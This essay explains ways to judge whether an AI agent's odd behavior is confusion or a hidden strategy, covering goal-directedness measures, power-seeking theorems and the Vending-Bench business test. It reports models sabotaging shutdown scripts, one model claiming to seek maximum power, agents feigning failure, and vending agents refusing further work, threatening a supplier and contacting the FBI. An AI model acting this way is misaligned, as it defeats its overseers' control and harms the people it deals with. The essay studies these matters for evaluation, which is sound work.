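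The study's 175 questions were chosen to rule out two innocent reasons for varied answers. The first is ambiguity. In one well-known experiment, models told to allow themselves to be shut down often sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish their work. Later researchers found that this resistance, which had looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. The second reason is indifference. A model forced to choose which country's citizens to save will pick one even if it has no preference. When one team added a neutral option, GPT-4o took it in every comparison.

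An AI assistant that books an aisle seat on Monday and a window seat on Tuesday may have had no instructions about which to book and no preference of its own. In that case, the change of seat wouldn't support a critic who sees confusion or a defender who sees a hidden plan.

On clear questions about things that matter, the 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradicted themselves. On average they held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and each model gave a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The questions were short, so this result doesn't conflict with the finding that errors become less consistent over long tasks. Graham and colleagues don't claim to have proved these models coherent, and they note that their idea of a clear-cut question resembles what companies train their models to answer, which may favor the standard models.

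Models retrained on a narrow set of bad examples did much worse. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. When asked whether it had goals that its developers never intended, it once answered that it always strives for maximum power and influence, and another time that it wanted to make the world a better place. It gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. Someone who read only the answer about power might reasonably suspect a hidden goal, but the other answers make it hard to say what that goal would be.

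Twenty answers are still too few to catch a rare lapse. If a model contradicts its usual position one time in ten, 20 answers have about an 88% chance of including a contradiction. If it does so one time in a thousand, the chance is about 2%.

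## Scoring a proposed goal by prediction and simplicity

Someone who defends an agent whose behavior looks odd often attributes a particular goal to it. An observer can score that goal by how much better it predicts the agent's choices than guessing does.

### Ten choices between two suppliers

Suppose an AI agent orders printer paper ten times, each time from supplier A or supplier B. If it chooses at random, any particular sequence of orders has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024.

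A defender says beforehand that the agent wants to save money. He allows for slips, so he predicts that it will choose the cheaper supplier 90% of the time. If it does so all ten times, his prediction gave that sequence a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349,

which is about 357 times what chance gave it. If the agent picks the more expensive supplier once, the advantage falls to about 40, and if it does so twice, to 4.4. With three such orders the advantage is about 0.5, so he would have done better to guess.

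Suppose he says only that the agent has some goal or other. There are 1,024 possible sequences of orders, and for each one we can invent a goal that recommends it. He considers all of these goals equally likely and assumes, as before, that the agent follows its goal 90% of the time. Whatever the agent does, one goal matches all ten orders, ten match nine of them, 45 match eight, and so on. The probabilities of the actual sequence under the 1,024 goals therefore always add up to 1, and their average is 1/1,024. This is the same probability that chance gives, so his advantage over chance is exactly 1.

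He can do better by giving simple goals more weight. A common rule gives a weight of 2⁻ⁿ to a goal that takes n bits to describe. If "save money" takes four bits, it gets a weight of 1/16, and a perfect match still gives him an advantage of about 357/16, or 22, even if none of his other goals helps. A goal that lists the ten orders matches just as well but takes ten bits, so its advantage is only 357/1,024, or about 0.35, which is worse than chance. With this rule the defender can even name the goal after seeing the orders, as long as he fixed the weights beforehand.

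### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a more general version of this comparison. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (entropy is a measure of randomness).

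The observer names the decisions he wants to explain and a utility function. He then works out how an agent with that utility function would behave at every level of competence, from the worst possible to the best. A level of competence here means an average utility that the agent could get, and for each level he uses the most random behavior that achieves it. That way he assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and its competence. He picks the level that best predicts what the agent actually does, and compares it with guessing:

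score = average log-probability under the best prediction − average log-probability under even guessing.

The team's example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting level of competence predicts that it will go the right way 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the average log-probability of this prediction is

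0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Predicting each option with probability 1/2 gets ln(1/2), or about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

Scores add up over a series of decisions. If the paper-buying agent picks the cheaper supplier nine times in ten, its score over ten orders is about 3.68, the natural logarithm of 40, which was the defender's advantage when the agent made one mistake. A longer task therefore gives the agent more chances to show that it has a goal.

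A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior can be predicted perfectly from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that those who dislike this can give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance. Keeping the positive score is useful for assessing the hidden-strategy defense, because if a system feigns incoherence by failing every test it could have passed, its results will look far too bad to be accidental.

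### A walk beside a cliff

The team tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid with four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. Wind pushes it one extra square up three times in ten.

MacDermott and colleagues scored each agent in two ways. They used the real point system as the utility function, and they also used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent.

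In one experiment they made the goal easier to reach by adding squares to it, and scored an agent that played perfectly each time:

| Goal squares | Score for the real point system | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As with optimization power, reaching a goal counts for less when more routes lead to it. The best goal found kept a high score because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal limited to those squares predicts its route better. In the first row, the goal found by the search scored lower than the real point system, so the search evidently missed the best one. The team treats the search results as lower bounds.

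In the other experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. Its scores fell toward zero as the share of random actions rose from 10% to 90%, as they should. But even at 10%, it scored only 2.4 for the real point system, compared with 37.8 for the perfect player. This is probably because the measure bases competence on the average result, which a few random steps beside a cliff can ruin even if the agent usually takes the best step. A low score for one goal is therefore weak evidence against that goal when a few slips can greatly lower the average result. The search for the best goal still gave this agent 26.1.

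### Goals about results

Shah's construction, in which an agent values doing exactly what it does, would score perfectly if this measure allowed it. MacDermott and colleagues exclude it by letting the observer consider only goals about results, not the agent's own actions.

A mouse that always went left, wherever the cheese was, would score 0.69 if its goal could be about its own moves, because the goal "go left" would predict every move. If the goal could only be about getting the cheese, the mouse would score 0, because it would succeed half the time and no assumed level of competence would predict its moves better than a coin flip.

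The observer still has to choose the results carefully. If they include a complete log of the agent's commands, the trivial goal comes back as "make the log read exactly like this". The team warns that it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text, since that text is the model's behavior. The observer may also leave out the result the agent cares about. A low score means the chosen results provide little evidence of a goal, so the agent may still have a goal concerning something else.

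A defender doesn't have to say exactly what the agent wants from a result. He may suspect, for example, that a video recommender is trying to change its users' tastes, without knowing in which direction. The observer can then score every utility function over users' tastes and keep the one that scores best. The mouse and cheese example effectively has only three utility functions to try, because the mouse can want the cheese, want to avoid it, or not care.

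If goals must be about results, even the claim that an agent has an unknown goal yields some predictions. The 1,024 goals in the supplier example yielded none because each fit a different sequence. But the same step can serve many goals about results. If a corridor forks, with one room to the left and nine to the right, and a robot has an errand in one of them but you have no idea which, you should expect it to turn right 90% of the time. A robot that turns at random goes right half the time, so a right turn favors the hypothesis that the robot has an errand by 1.8 to 1. If the robot turns right in ten such buildings, with a separate errand in each, the odds are 1.8¹⁰ to 1, or about 357 to 1. That is as good as the defender's result with the suppliers, although nobody specified the errands.

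Xu and Rivera (2024) base a measure on this idea in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. It compares how much more likely a behavior is to result from picking a reward at random and finding a nearly optimal way to get it than from picking a behavior at random. They generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, and trained simple classifiers to tell the two kinds of behavior apart. The best clue was whether the agent stayed where it was. Agents pursuing a reward tended to move on and to pass through states with more ways out. These were toy problems, but the results suggest that a defender can make a modest prediction before knowing what an agent is after.

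### Plans that pay off later

A defender may say that an agent's plan will make sense only in December. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues limits this excuse. Suppose that the agent's decisions affect some later result only by way of an intermediate state, such as the state of a company at the end of March. Then

score for the later result ≤ score for the intermediate state,

where each score uses the best utility function over the thing in question.

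The proof is short. Take any utility function u over later results t. Give each intermediate state s the average utility of what follows it:

v(s) = the sum over all t of P(t | s) × u(t).

The agent's decisions affect t only through s, so the probabilities P(t | s) don't depend on what it decided. Any behavior therefore has the same average utility under v as under u, and the two utility functions make the same predictions about the agent. So the best goal about the intermediate state must predict the agent at least as well as the best goal about the later result.

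Suppose an AI agent fills three warehouses with copper in March because it expects to sell the copper at a high price in December. If the purchases affect its December profits only through the situation at the end of March, then some goal about the end of March predicts the purchases just as well. An observer can therefore get evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal without waiting until December.

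This condition is hard to meet, though. "The situation at the end of March" has to include everything through which the purchases could affect later events, including what rival traders now believe and any notes the agent has left for itself. It also has to include background facts that influenced both the purchases and the later price, such as a strike at a large mine. The theorem doesn't apply to an observer who looks only at the agent's bank balance and sees it lose money.

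Even when the condition holds, the intermediate goal may be very hard to find. A chess master wants checkmate, and some goal about the position after her next move predicts that move equally well. But to write that goal down, you would have to score every position, which requires understanding chess. A sufficiently detailed description of March may also reveal every action the agent took, in which case a trivial goal fits again.

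So the defender can still say that we wouldn't recognize the evidence before December, but he can't say that no evidence will exist. If he understands the plan well enough to believe in it, he should be able to name something to look for in March, such as full warehouses.

### When the best play looks random

This measure cannot distinguish some good strategies from noise. In a hypothetical example, not taken from MacDermott and colleagues, two perfect players play rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round. Because an opponent could exploit any pattern, each player picks among the three moves at random, with equal probability. Either player would score 0, the same as someone who moved at random without trying to win.

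The observer can distinguish them by changing the stakes. Say that a win with rock now pays two dollars, while other wins still pay one. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the average winnings from each move are

rock: 2s − p
paper: r − s
scissors: p − 2r.

A perfect player chooses her own probabilities so that no move gives her opponent an advantage. That requires all three expressions to equal zero, which gives 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors. Rock now pays more, which makes it tempting, but she plays it less often than before because paper beats it. The toddler doesn't know about the new rule and still plays each move about a third of the time.

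If someone plays 25 rocks, 50 papers and 25 scissors in a hundred rounds, the record is about 360 times as likely from a perfect player as from the toddler. But maximum entropy goal-directedness would still be 0 against a perfect opponent, because all three moves earn the same on average, so knowing that the player wants to win money gives no reason to expect one move over another. The observer has to work out from the rules how a perfect player would mix her moves, and then check whether this player mixes them the same way.

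An evaluator could run a similar test on an AI agent that seems to be deliberately failing at random. The defender would calculate how often a strategic agent should fail when a failure costs $1, $10 or $100, and the evaluator would vary the cost. An honest agent might also check its work more carefully when more money is at stake, so a drop in failures wouldn't be enough to show that the agent is strategic. The failure rates should also be close to the defender's calculated rates.

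### Agents and devices

If assuming a goal predicts a system's behavior better than chance, that doesn't show the system has the goal, since a coin that always lands heads can also be predicted better than chance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) therefore compares describing a system as an agent, by what it is trying to achieve, with describing it as a device, by a rule that connects inputs to outputs. The method assigns the two descriptions equal probability at first, then updates according to how well each predicts the system's behavior, giving more weight to simpler rules and goals.

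A falling stone is better described as a device than as something with a goal. A goal of reaching the ground would not explain why the stone follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a close call, because the rule "turn on the heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near 68 degrees" are about equally simple. The neural network that AlphaGo used to propose moves is a long list of numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description.

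The team tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle could have the goal of reaching any one of the balloons. Described as a device, it could follow any rule that chose the next move based on the last move and whatever was directly in front of it. Both descriptions allowed for some moves that departed from the goal or rule.

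| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The triangle wasted 30 steps on its long detour, but the balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it was still good evidence of a goal. This example helps anyone defending the claim that a clumsy system has a goal.

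The random triangle shows why an observer should always include chance in the comparison. The method gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but both the device and agent descriptions predicted its moves worse than chance. Treating the four directions as equally likely would have given the actual moves about 20 times the probability that the device description did, and about 240 times the probability that the agent description did.

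Orseau and colleagues also tested a triangle that headed for one balloon but turned toward another before it arrived. The device description scored much better than the agent description when the agent could have only one goal. When they let the agent change its goal, the agent description scored better by an even larger margin.

This resembles the hidden-strategy defender who finds a new goal for each odd action, but here each new goal carries a penalty. After t steps, the method gives a change of goal a probability of 1/(t + 1) and divides this among the four balloons. A change after 20 steps is therefore penalized by a factor of 21 × 4, or 84. Predicting one move correctly gains at most a factor of 4 over guessing, and three correct predictions gain at most 4³, or 64, so the new goal has to predict at least four more moves to make up for the penalty. A defender who needs a new goal every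 two moves will score worse relative to guessing with each change.

Winning this comparison doesn't make the triangle coherent, because walking halfway to one balloon and then leaving for another wastes the first half of the trip.

The comparison also depends on which parts of each description count toward its score. The agent description includes a planner that finds the best route to any balloon, and this planner isn't counted. A device description could include the same planner and a goal in its rule, but there the planner would count. If the score penalizes only length, the agent description can therefore win by no more than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing computing time as well. But if the agent's planning time still isn't counted, nearly everything may look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty for complicated goals. These choices are reasonable,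 but other reasonable choices could give different odds.

### Strange goals and ordinary mistakes

Suppose an agent's behavior is perfectly predictable but looks foolish. A critic says it has an ordinary goal and makes mistakes, while a defender says it has a strange goal and pursues it well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity can't settle the matter.

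They divide an agent into a reward function, which says what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its mistakes. They then show that three absurd combinations reproduce any behavior:

- a planner that ignores the reward function and always behaves in this way, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does
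- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent in fact does.

Each of these accounts is barely longer than a description of the behavior itself. The account people would consider sensible, with human wants and biases, seems likely to be much longer. Penalizing computing time as well doesn't remove the problem, because a planner that doesn't use its reward function takes no more time than the behavior it copies.

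Every sensible account of an agent's behavior also has an opposite. An agent that wants something and plans well will do the same things as an agent that wants the reverse and plans in exactly the wrong way, and describing the second agent takes only a couple of extra minus signs.

Their example is a poker player called Alice, who holds a strong hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, has two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think he is unlikely to have the two cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has them. The two goals are exact opposites in that hand, but both lead her to call.

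KataGo's losses allow a similar pair of explanations. Its goal may be to win, and it misjudges rings of stones. Or its goal may be to win except when an opponent attacks a ring, in which case it aims to lose and does so expertly. The program's estimates of its chances support the first explanation, but those are evidence from inside the program. We also know that its developers trained it to win. Armstrong and Mindermann would rely on assumptions of this sort, which an observer can't get from the moves alone. They think people agree about each other's mistakes as often as they do because they share such assumptions.

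A critic on LessWrong replied that the argument would work equally well against physics. We could describe the history of the universe by its laws and starting conditions, but we could also suppose that it started as an empty void, with the single law that everything we have observed then happens. If physicists can still use simplicity to find the right laws, perhaps we can use it to find the right goals.

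The critic also found a gap in the reasoning. The absurd combinations contain a full description of the behavior, and the shortest such description may be to run the sensible planner on the sensible reward function. The sensible account would then be slightly simpler than the absurd ones. It may be very long, but that doesn't show that a shorter one exists. The critic still suspected that simplicity would be insufficient for other reasons.

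This is a good objection to the claim that sensible accounts are much more complicated than absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann label that claim a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. The objection is weaker against the point about opposites. Suppose the minus signs cost three bits. Simplicity then favors the straightforward account by 8 to 1, and no further observation of the agent can raise those odds, because both accounts predict the same behavior in every situation. This advantage also depends on the language we write the descriptions in. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language that makes the sensible account the shortest of all.

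Their result doesn't refute prediction-based scoring, since they assume that the observer can predict everything the agent will do. They want to know what people prefer so that a machine could serve those preferences, and a machine that served the opposite ones would be a disaster. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the same distinction between attributing goals to predict someone's behavior and attributing them to find out what he wants. An observer who is worried that an AI agent will seize a power station doesn't have to choose between two accounts that make the same predictions about everything the agent will ever do.

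The result matters for the coherence claim because that claim is about more capable successors. Suppose developers improve Alice's planner and leave her goal alone. She will win more money if she wants money, but she will get better at losing if she wants to please Bob. The two accounts fit her current behavior equally well but lead to different predictions about her behavior after the improvement. A defender who says that a strange goal explains today's behavior, and that tomorrow's systems will pursue the same goal more effectively, therefore needs a reason to prefer that account to the one that attributes the behavior to mistakes. That reason could come from how developers trained the agent or from how it works inside.

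### The observer's share in the score

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, and they support this with variations on the mouse-and-cheese example.

If there is no cheese, a mouse that is desperate for cheese and a mouse that is out for a walk may behave alike, and the measure gives both 0. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every move is equally good for a mouse that wants to reach the black hole.

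These cases show that a score of 0 doesn't mean the mouse wants nothing. But 0 is a sensible answer if the score measures evidence, because watching a mouse in a room without cheese shouldn't tell us whether it likes cheese. To find out, the observer should put cheese in the room. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a related method by Everitt and colleagues, which first measures what a system can do and then how much of that ability it uses on a task. This would help with a stone, which couldn't go to the cheese even if it wanted to, and with a system that seems to be holding back.

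They also point out that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. It may also want to keep the cheese from somebody else. An observer can distinguish many of these goals by offering bread or a second piece of cheese. He can never distinguish all of them, since he can always add another condition to the goal. But a condition that makes no difference in any situation he cares about won't make his predictions less accurate.

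In Rajcic and Søgaard's most relevant case for the hidden-strategy defense, two mice compete for one piece of cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to believe, which depends on what the second expects of the first, and so on. Methods exist for working this out, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the usual models, with one agent in a passive environment, will fail when agents influence each other.

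That is a serious practical limit for defenders as much as for their critics. The full implications of saying that an AI agent is bluffing its rivals may be too hard to calculate, but a defender can still test a simpler consequence. For example, a mouse that goes the wrong way to bluff its rivals should stop when it is alone, whereas a mouse with a poor sense of smell should go the wrong way just as often.

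Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on the observer, who chooses the results, the set of goals, the weights and the alternative explanation. An exam mark also depends on who set the questions, but two examiners with the same answer key should give the same mark. Once a defender and a critic agree on the observer's four choices before a test, neither can decide what the score will be. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, which seems compatible with scoring the goals proposed for those agents.

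Their objection applies more strongly to comparisons between systems, which any test of the coherence claim requires. A mouse that can go in two directions scores at most 0.69 for one decision, while a mouse that can go in four can score up to ln 4, or about 1.39. A more capable AI system with more tools could therefore score higher without following its goal any more consistently. MacDermott and colleagues add that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if their opening moves differ, because they then spend their time in different places. To test whether coherence rises with capability, an evaluator should give every system the same options and the same list of possible goals, and start each from many different positions.

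## Resources and influence as evidence of strategy

An AI agent with an unknown plan should usually want money, because money helps with most plans. Staff, computing power and permission to act without asking help with many plans too. If an agent's odd behavior is strategic, the agent should therefore tend to end up with more of these than if it had behaved normally. Someone defending the hidden-strategy explanation can predict this without knowing the agent's ultimate goal.

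### Why most goals favor keeping options open

According to J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both think we should expect a superintelligent agent to want to survive, keep its current desires, improve itself and acquire resources, even if we know nothing about what it ultimately wants. Omohundro argued for this idea in 2008, and Bostrom later called it instrumental convergence.

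*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical result about agents in an environment with a finite set of states, where actions move the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect the most reward over time.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. If being off is worth 3 and the rooms are worth 2, 1 and 0, the robot should switch itself off. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers, and in 18 of them a room is worth 3, so the robot should stay on. Swapping the values of "off" and any room turns an assignment that favors switching off into one that favors staying on.

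The proof relies on swaps like this. Roughly, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, and the agent can't reach either set any other way, then at least as many assignments favor the first action as favor the second.

The team also defines power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state s, and V(s) is the total reward it can collect from there if it acts optimally. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2. A robot one step away from three rooms where it could settle has a power of 3/4, because it can choose the best of the three.

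Rohin Shah, who showed that any behavior maximizes some utility function, was a member of this team. The two results are compatible because the team's result covers only rewards that depend on the current state. This excludes a function that gives 1 to an agent's exact history and 0 to every other history.

Turner and colleagues' theorem covers optimal agents that can see the whole state of their environment, and money does not appear in it. They only conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They caution that trained agents are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

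Gaining power can also be a waste of time. In one example, an agent can go straight to a place that leads to two destinations, or first pass through another place that also leads to a third. The longer route offers more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But if the rewards are random, the third destination is the best only a third of the time, so the agent should take the direct route two times in three. An observer who expected a strategic agent to collect every available option would usually be wrong about this agent.

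### What random desires imply

Gallow examines the argument by treating an agent's desires as a random draw. He assumes that we have no reason to expect one possible world to satisfy the agent better than another, that the agent is as likely to like a world more than average as to like it less by the same amount, and that its desire for one world is independent of its desires for others. These assumptions imply that, for any two actions with different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. If it can either buy copper or leave its money in the bank, we should give each choice a probability of one half.

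This seems to conflict with the idea that most goals favor having money, but Gallow allows a wider range of goals. His possible worlds include what the agent does, so an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may also prefer not to stop to gather computers. Allowing such desires is realistic, but it brings back the problem with Shah's construction, because some desires make any given action the best one. A defender who wants to predict that a strategic agent will gather resources therefore has to assume that its goals are only about results, as MacDermott and colleagues do when they score goals.

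Gallow finds that an agent with random desires will lean toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping its current desires in many simple cases, and toward actions that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent sees ten prizes, one per day, and can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If it must take one, the first is its favorite only one time in ten, so it should wait on the first day nine times in ten.

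But keeping choices open is different from staying safe. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again each time it survives. If it picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, it will probably play, because most of the plans begin with a round of roulette. An agent that likes to keep its choices open might risk its money in the same way.

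Even when resources would help an agent, getting them may require giving up something it values more. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to build up a fortune first. So a defender can't infer that an agent will seek money just because it would find money useful. The defender also has to consider what the agent would give up to get it.

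### From wanting power to taking over

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue. For example, he has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that an agent might pursue power without pursuing enough of it to disempower humanity, just as most people want to be paid but very few try to rule the world.

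He also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Anyone who accepts this can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if we reply that a sensible agent would see the Dreamland states as much the same, we can no longer infer much from "off" being a single state.

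A warehouse robot has three options if we count rooms and three hundred if we count shelves, so anyone using the hidden-strategy defense should specify the options before predicting which ones a strategic agent will favor.

Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled rewards may be poor evidence about the agents people actually build. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With the two numbers swapped, the values describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

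Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept much of this criticism. They note that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about people in other states. They regard the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments as an open question. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic problem that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent could rationally save for one project and then switch to another, so a growing bank balance wouldn't show that the agent will still want the same thing next year.

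These objections weaken the prediction of catastrophe more than they weaken the use of resources as evidence. To tell whether odd behavior is strategic, an observer only needs a setting in which a competent agent would clearly want more of something, even if it doesn't want the whole world. The easiest way to create such a setting is to tell the agent to make money.

### How much of a resource goes to waste

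An observer can also look at how an agent spends what it has. Sohl-Dickstein suggested this as a less subjective measure of coherence than his survey. For a living thing, he would identify a resource that limits its life, such as food, water, sunlight or time. For an organization, the resource could be money, time or the number of staff. He would then estimate

incoherence = share of the resource spent on activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction, or to the organization's mission.

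Sohl-Dickstein admits that this involves many judgment calls. He asks whether sexual signaling, such as a peacock's display, counts as directly linked to reproduction, whether play and learning count as survival, and how to classify the time an organization spends on fundraising. Suppose a charity spends 60% of its staff time running shelters, 30% raising money and 10% on office disputes. Its incoherence is 10% if fundraising counts as part of the mission and 40% if it doesn't. He hopes the overall trend will survive such choices, and thinks researchers should test whether it does.

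The hidden-strategy defense adds another judgment call, which is what mission to measure the spending against. If the charity's director secretly wants to run for mayor, the fundraising dinners may be the most purposeful thing she does. The measure needs a known mission, so spending on a hidden one looks like waste. Unless a defender has to name the hidden mission and say what the spending should achieve, he can answer any finding of waste by claiming that the spending served some other mission.

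### A simulated vending business

Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, tested in *Vending-Bench* whether language models could run a simple business for a long time. They gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots, and charged it $2 a day. The model had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices, collect the cash, and instruct a second AI agent that handled physical jobs such as restocking. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from prices, the weather and the day of the week.

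Each model got five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A run ended early if the model couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. One person also played for five hours. The models are old now, but the results show what a resource test can and can't establish:

| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth |
|---|---|---|
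| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet had the best average but increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. The breakdowns varied, but they usually began when the model assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of its delivery date, though it was due later that day. The restocking agent then reported that there was nothing to stock, and the model pursued something irrelevant instead of checking again later.

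In its shortest run, Sonnet announced that it was closing the business. When a $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI, and it eventually refused to do anything more. Haiku concluded that a supplier had cheated it, although the goods arrived after it had checked for them. It sent the supplier daily threats, demanded $30,926.50 and gave one second to comply.

A full memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson found only a weak correlation, 0.167, between the day a model's memory filled up and the day it stopped selling. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full.

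### Asking whether it paid

A defender could reasonably call Haiku's threats a bargaining tactic, since people do get refunds by threatening to sue. This hypothesis predicts that the threats would bring in money or goods, but they brought in neither, and the daily fee used up Haiku's funds while it waited. Sonnet's report to the FBI also brought in nothing. That run ended with $476, the original $500 minus twelve daily fees, while Sonnet's other four runs averaged about $2,650.

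Net worth is an imperfect score, though, because time in the simulation passes only when the model uses its tools, so a model that gives up early avoids most of the fees. Sonnet therefore finished its FBI run with a higher net worth than Haiku's average. A fair comparison would give every run the same number of days.

High net worth can also hide mistakes. In Sonnet's most successful run, its storage kept filling because it ordered new products when the machine ran low instead of using what it already had. A defender might call the growing stockpile an investment, and the score can't rule that out, because unsold goods are counted at what the model paid for them. The defender should predict that the model will later sell them at a profit.

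The worst o3-mini run shows why waste is hard to measure. The model started typing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and it accomplished nothing for about 1,300 messages. If messages are the limiting resource, it wasted about 65% of them. But if the messages are judged by their purpose, they were not wasted, because the model was trying to move on to the next day, which is part of running the business.

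Behavior that looks like a mistake can be profitable. Suppose a vending agent promises $3 refunds to forty customers and never sends them, keeping $120. Counting the broken promises only as errors would miss that they helped the business, but a forgetful agent would have kept the same $120. To tell the two apart, an evaluator could add a $15 penalty for each unpaid refund. An agent that withholds refunds for profit should then start paying them, while a forgetful one should keep forgetting. The forgetful agent should also make mistakes that cost it money, such as paying the same supplier twice.

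Competition makes it harder to tell a mistake from a strategy. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each running one vending machine. An agent that sells cola below cost in the Arena may have misread an invoice, or it may be trying to ruin a rival. If it is trying to ruin a rival, it should raise its price once the rival is gone. *AutoVend* notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and that some newer tests also trace gains and losses to particular actions. Anyone trying to explain odd behavior needs that kind of record, because an agent can make many blunders and still end the year with a profit.

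### Influence instead of coherence

Some critics of Sohl-Dickstein would rather drop coherence from the argument. One commenter rewrote the opening of Sohl-Dickstein's post, replacing AI with humans and humans with amoebas. The amoebas worry that humans will wipe them out with bleach and soap. They study how intelligence relates to coherence and conclude that creating humanity is unlikely to lead to "superamoeba pursuit of a misaligned goal", but this doesn't protect them from the bleach. The commenter added that the US Congress may rank near the bottom for coherence, but it still passes laws that bind everyone else.

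Another commenter suggested asking how much influence a system has on its environment. Helicopters and roads are very unlikely to appear unless someone tries to build them, so people are evidently good at getting results, even if their motives are confused. On this view, a system that is good enough at achieving outcomes we can't choose is dangerous whether or not it is a hot mess.

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that more intelligent agents might be less coherent and still more effective. He described effective capability roughly as a product:

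effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently.

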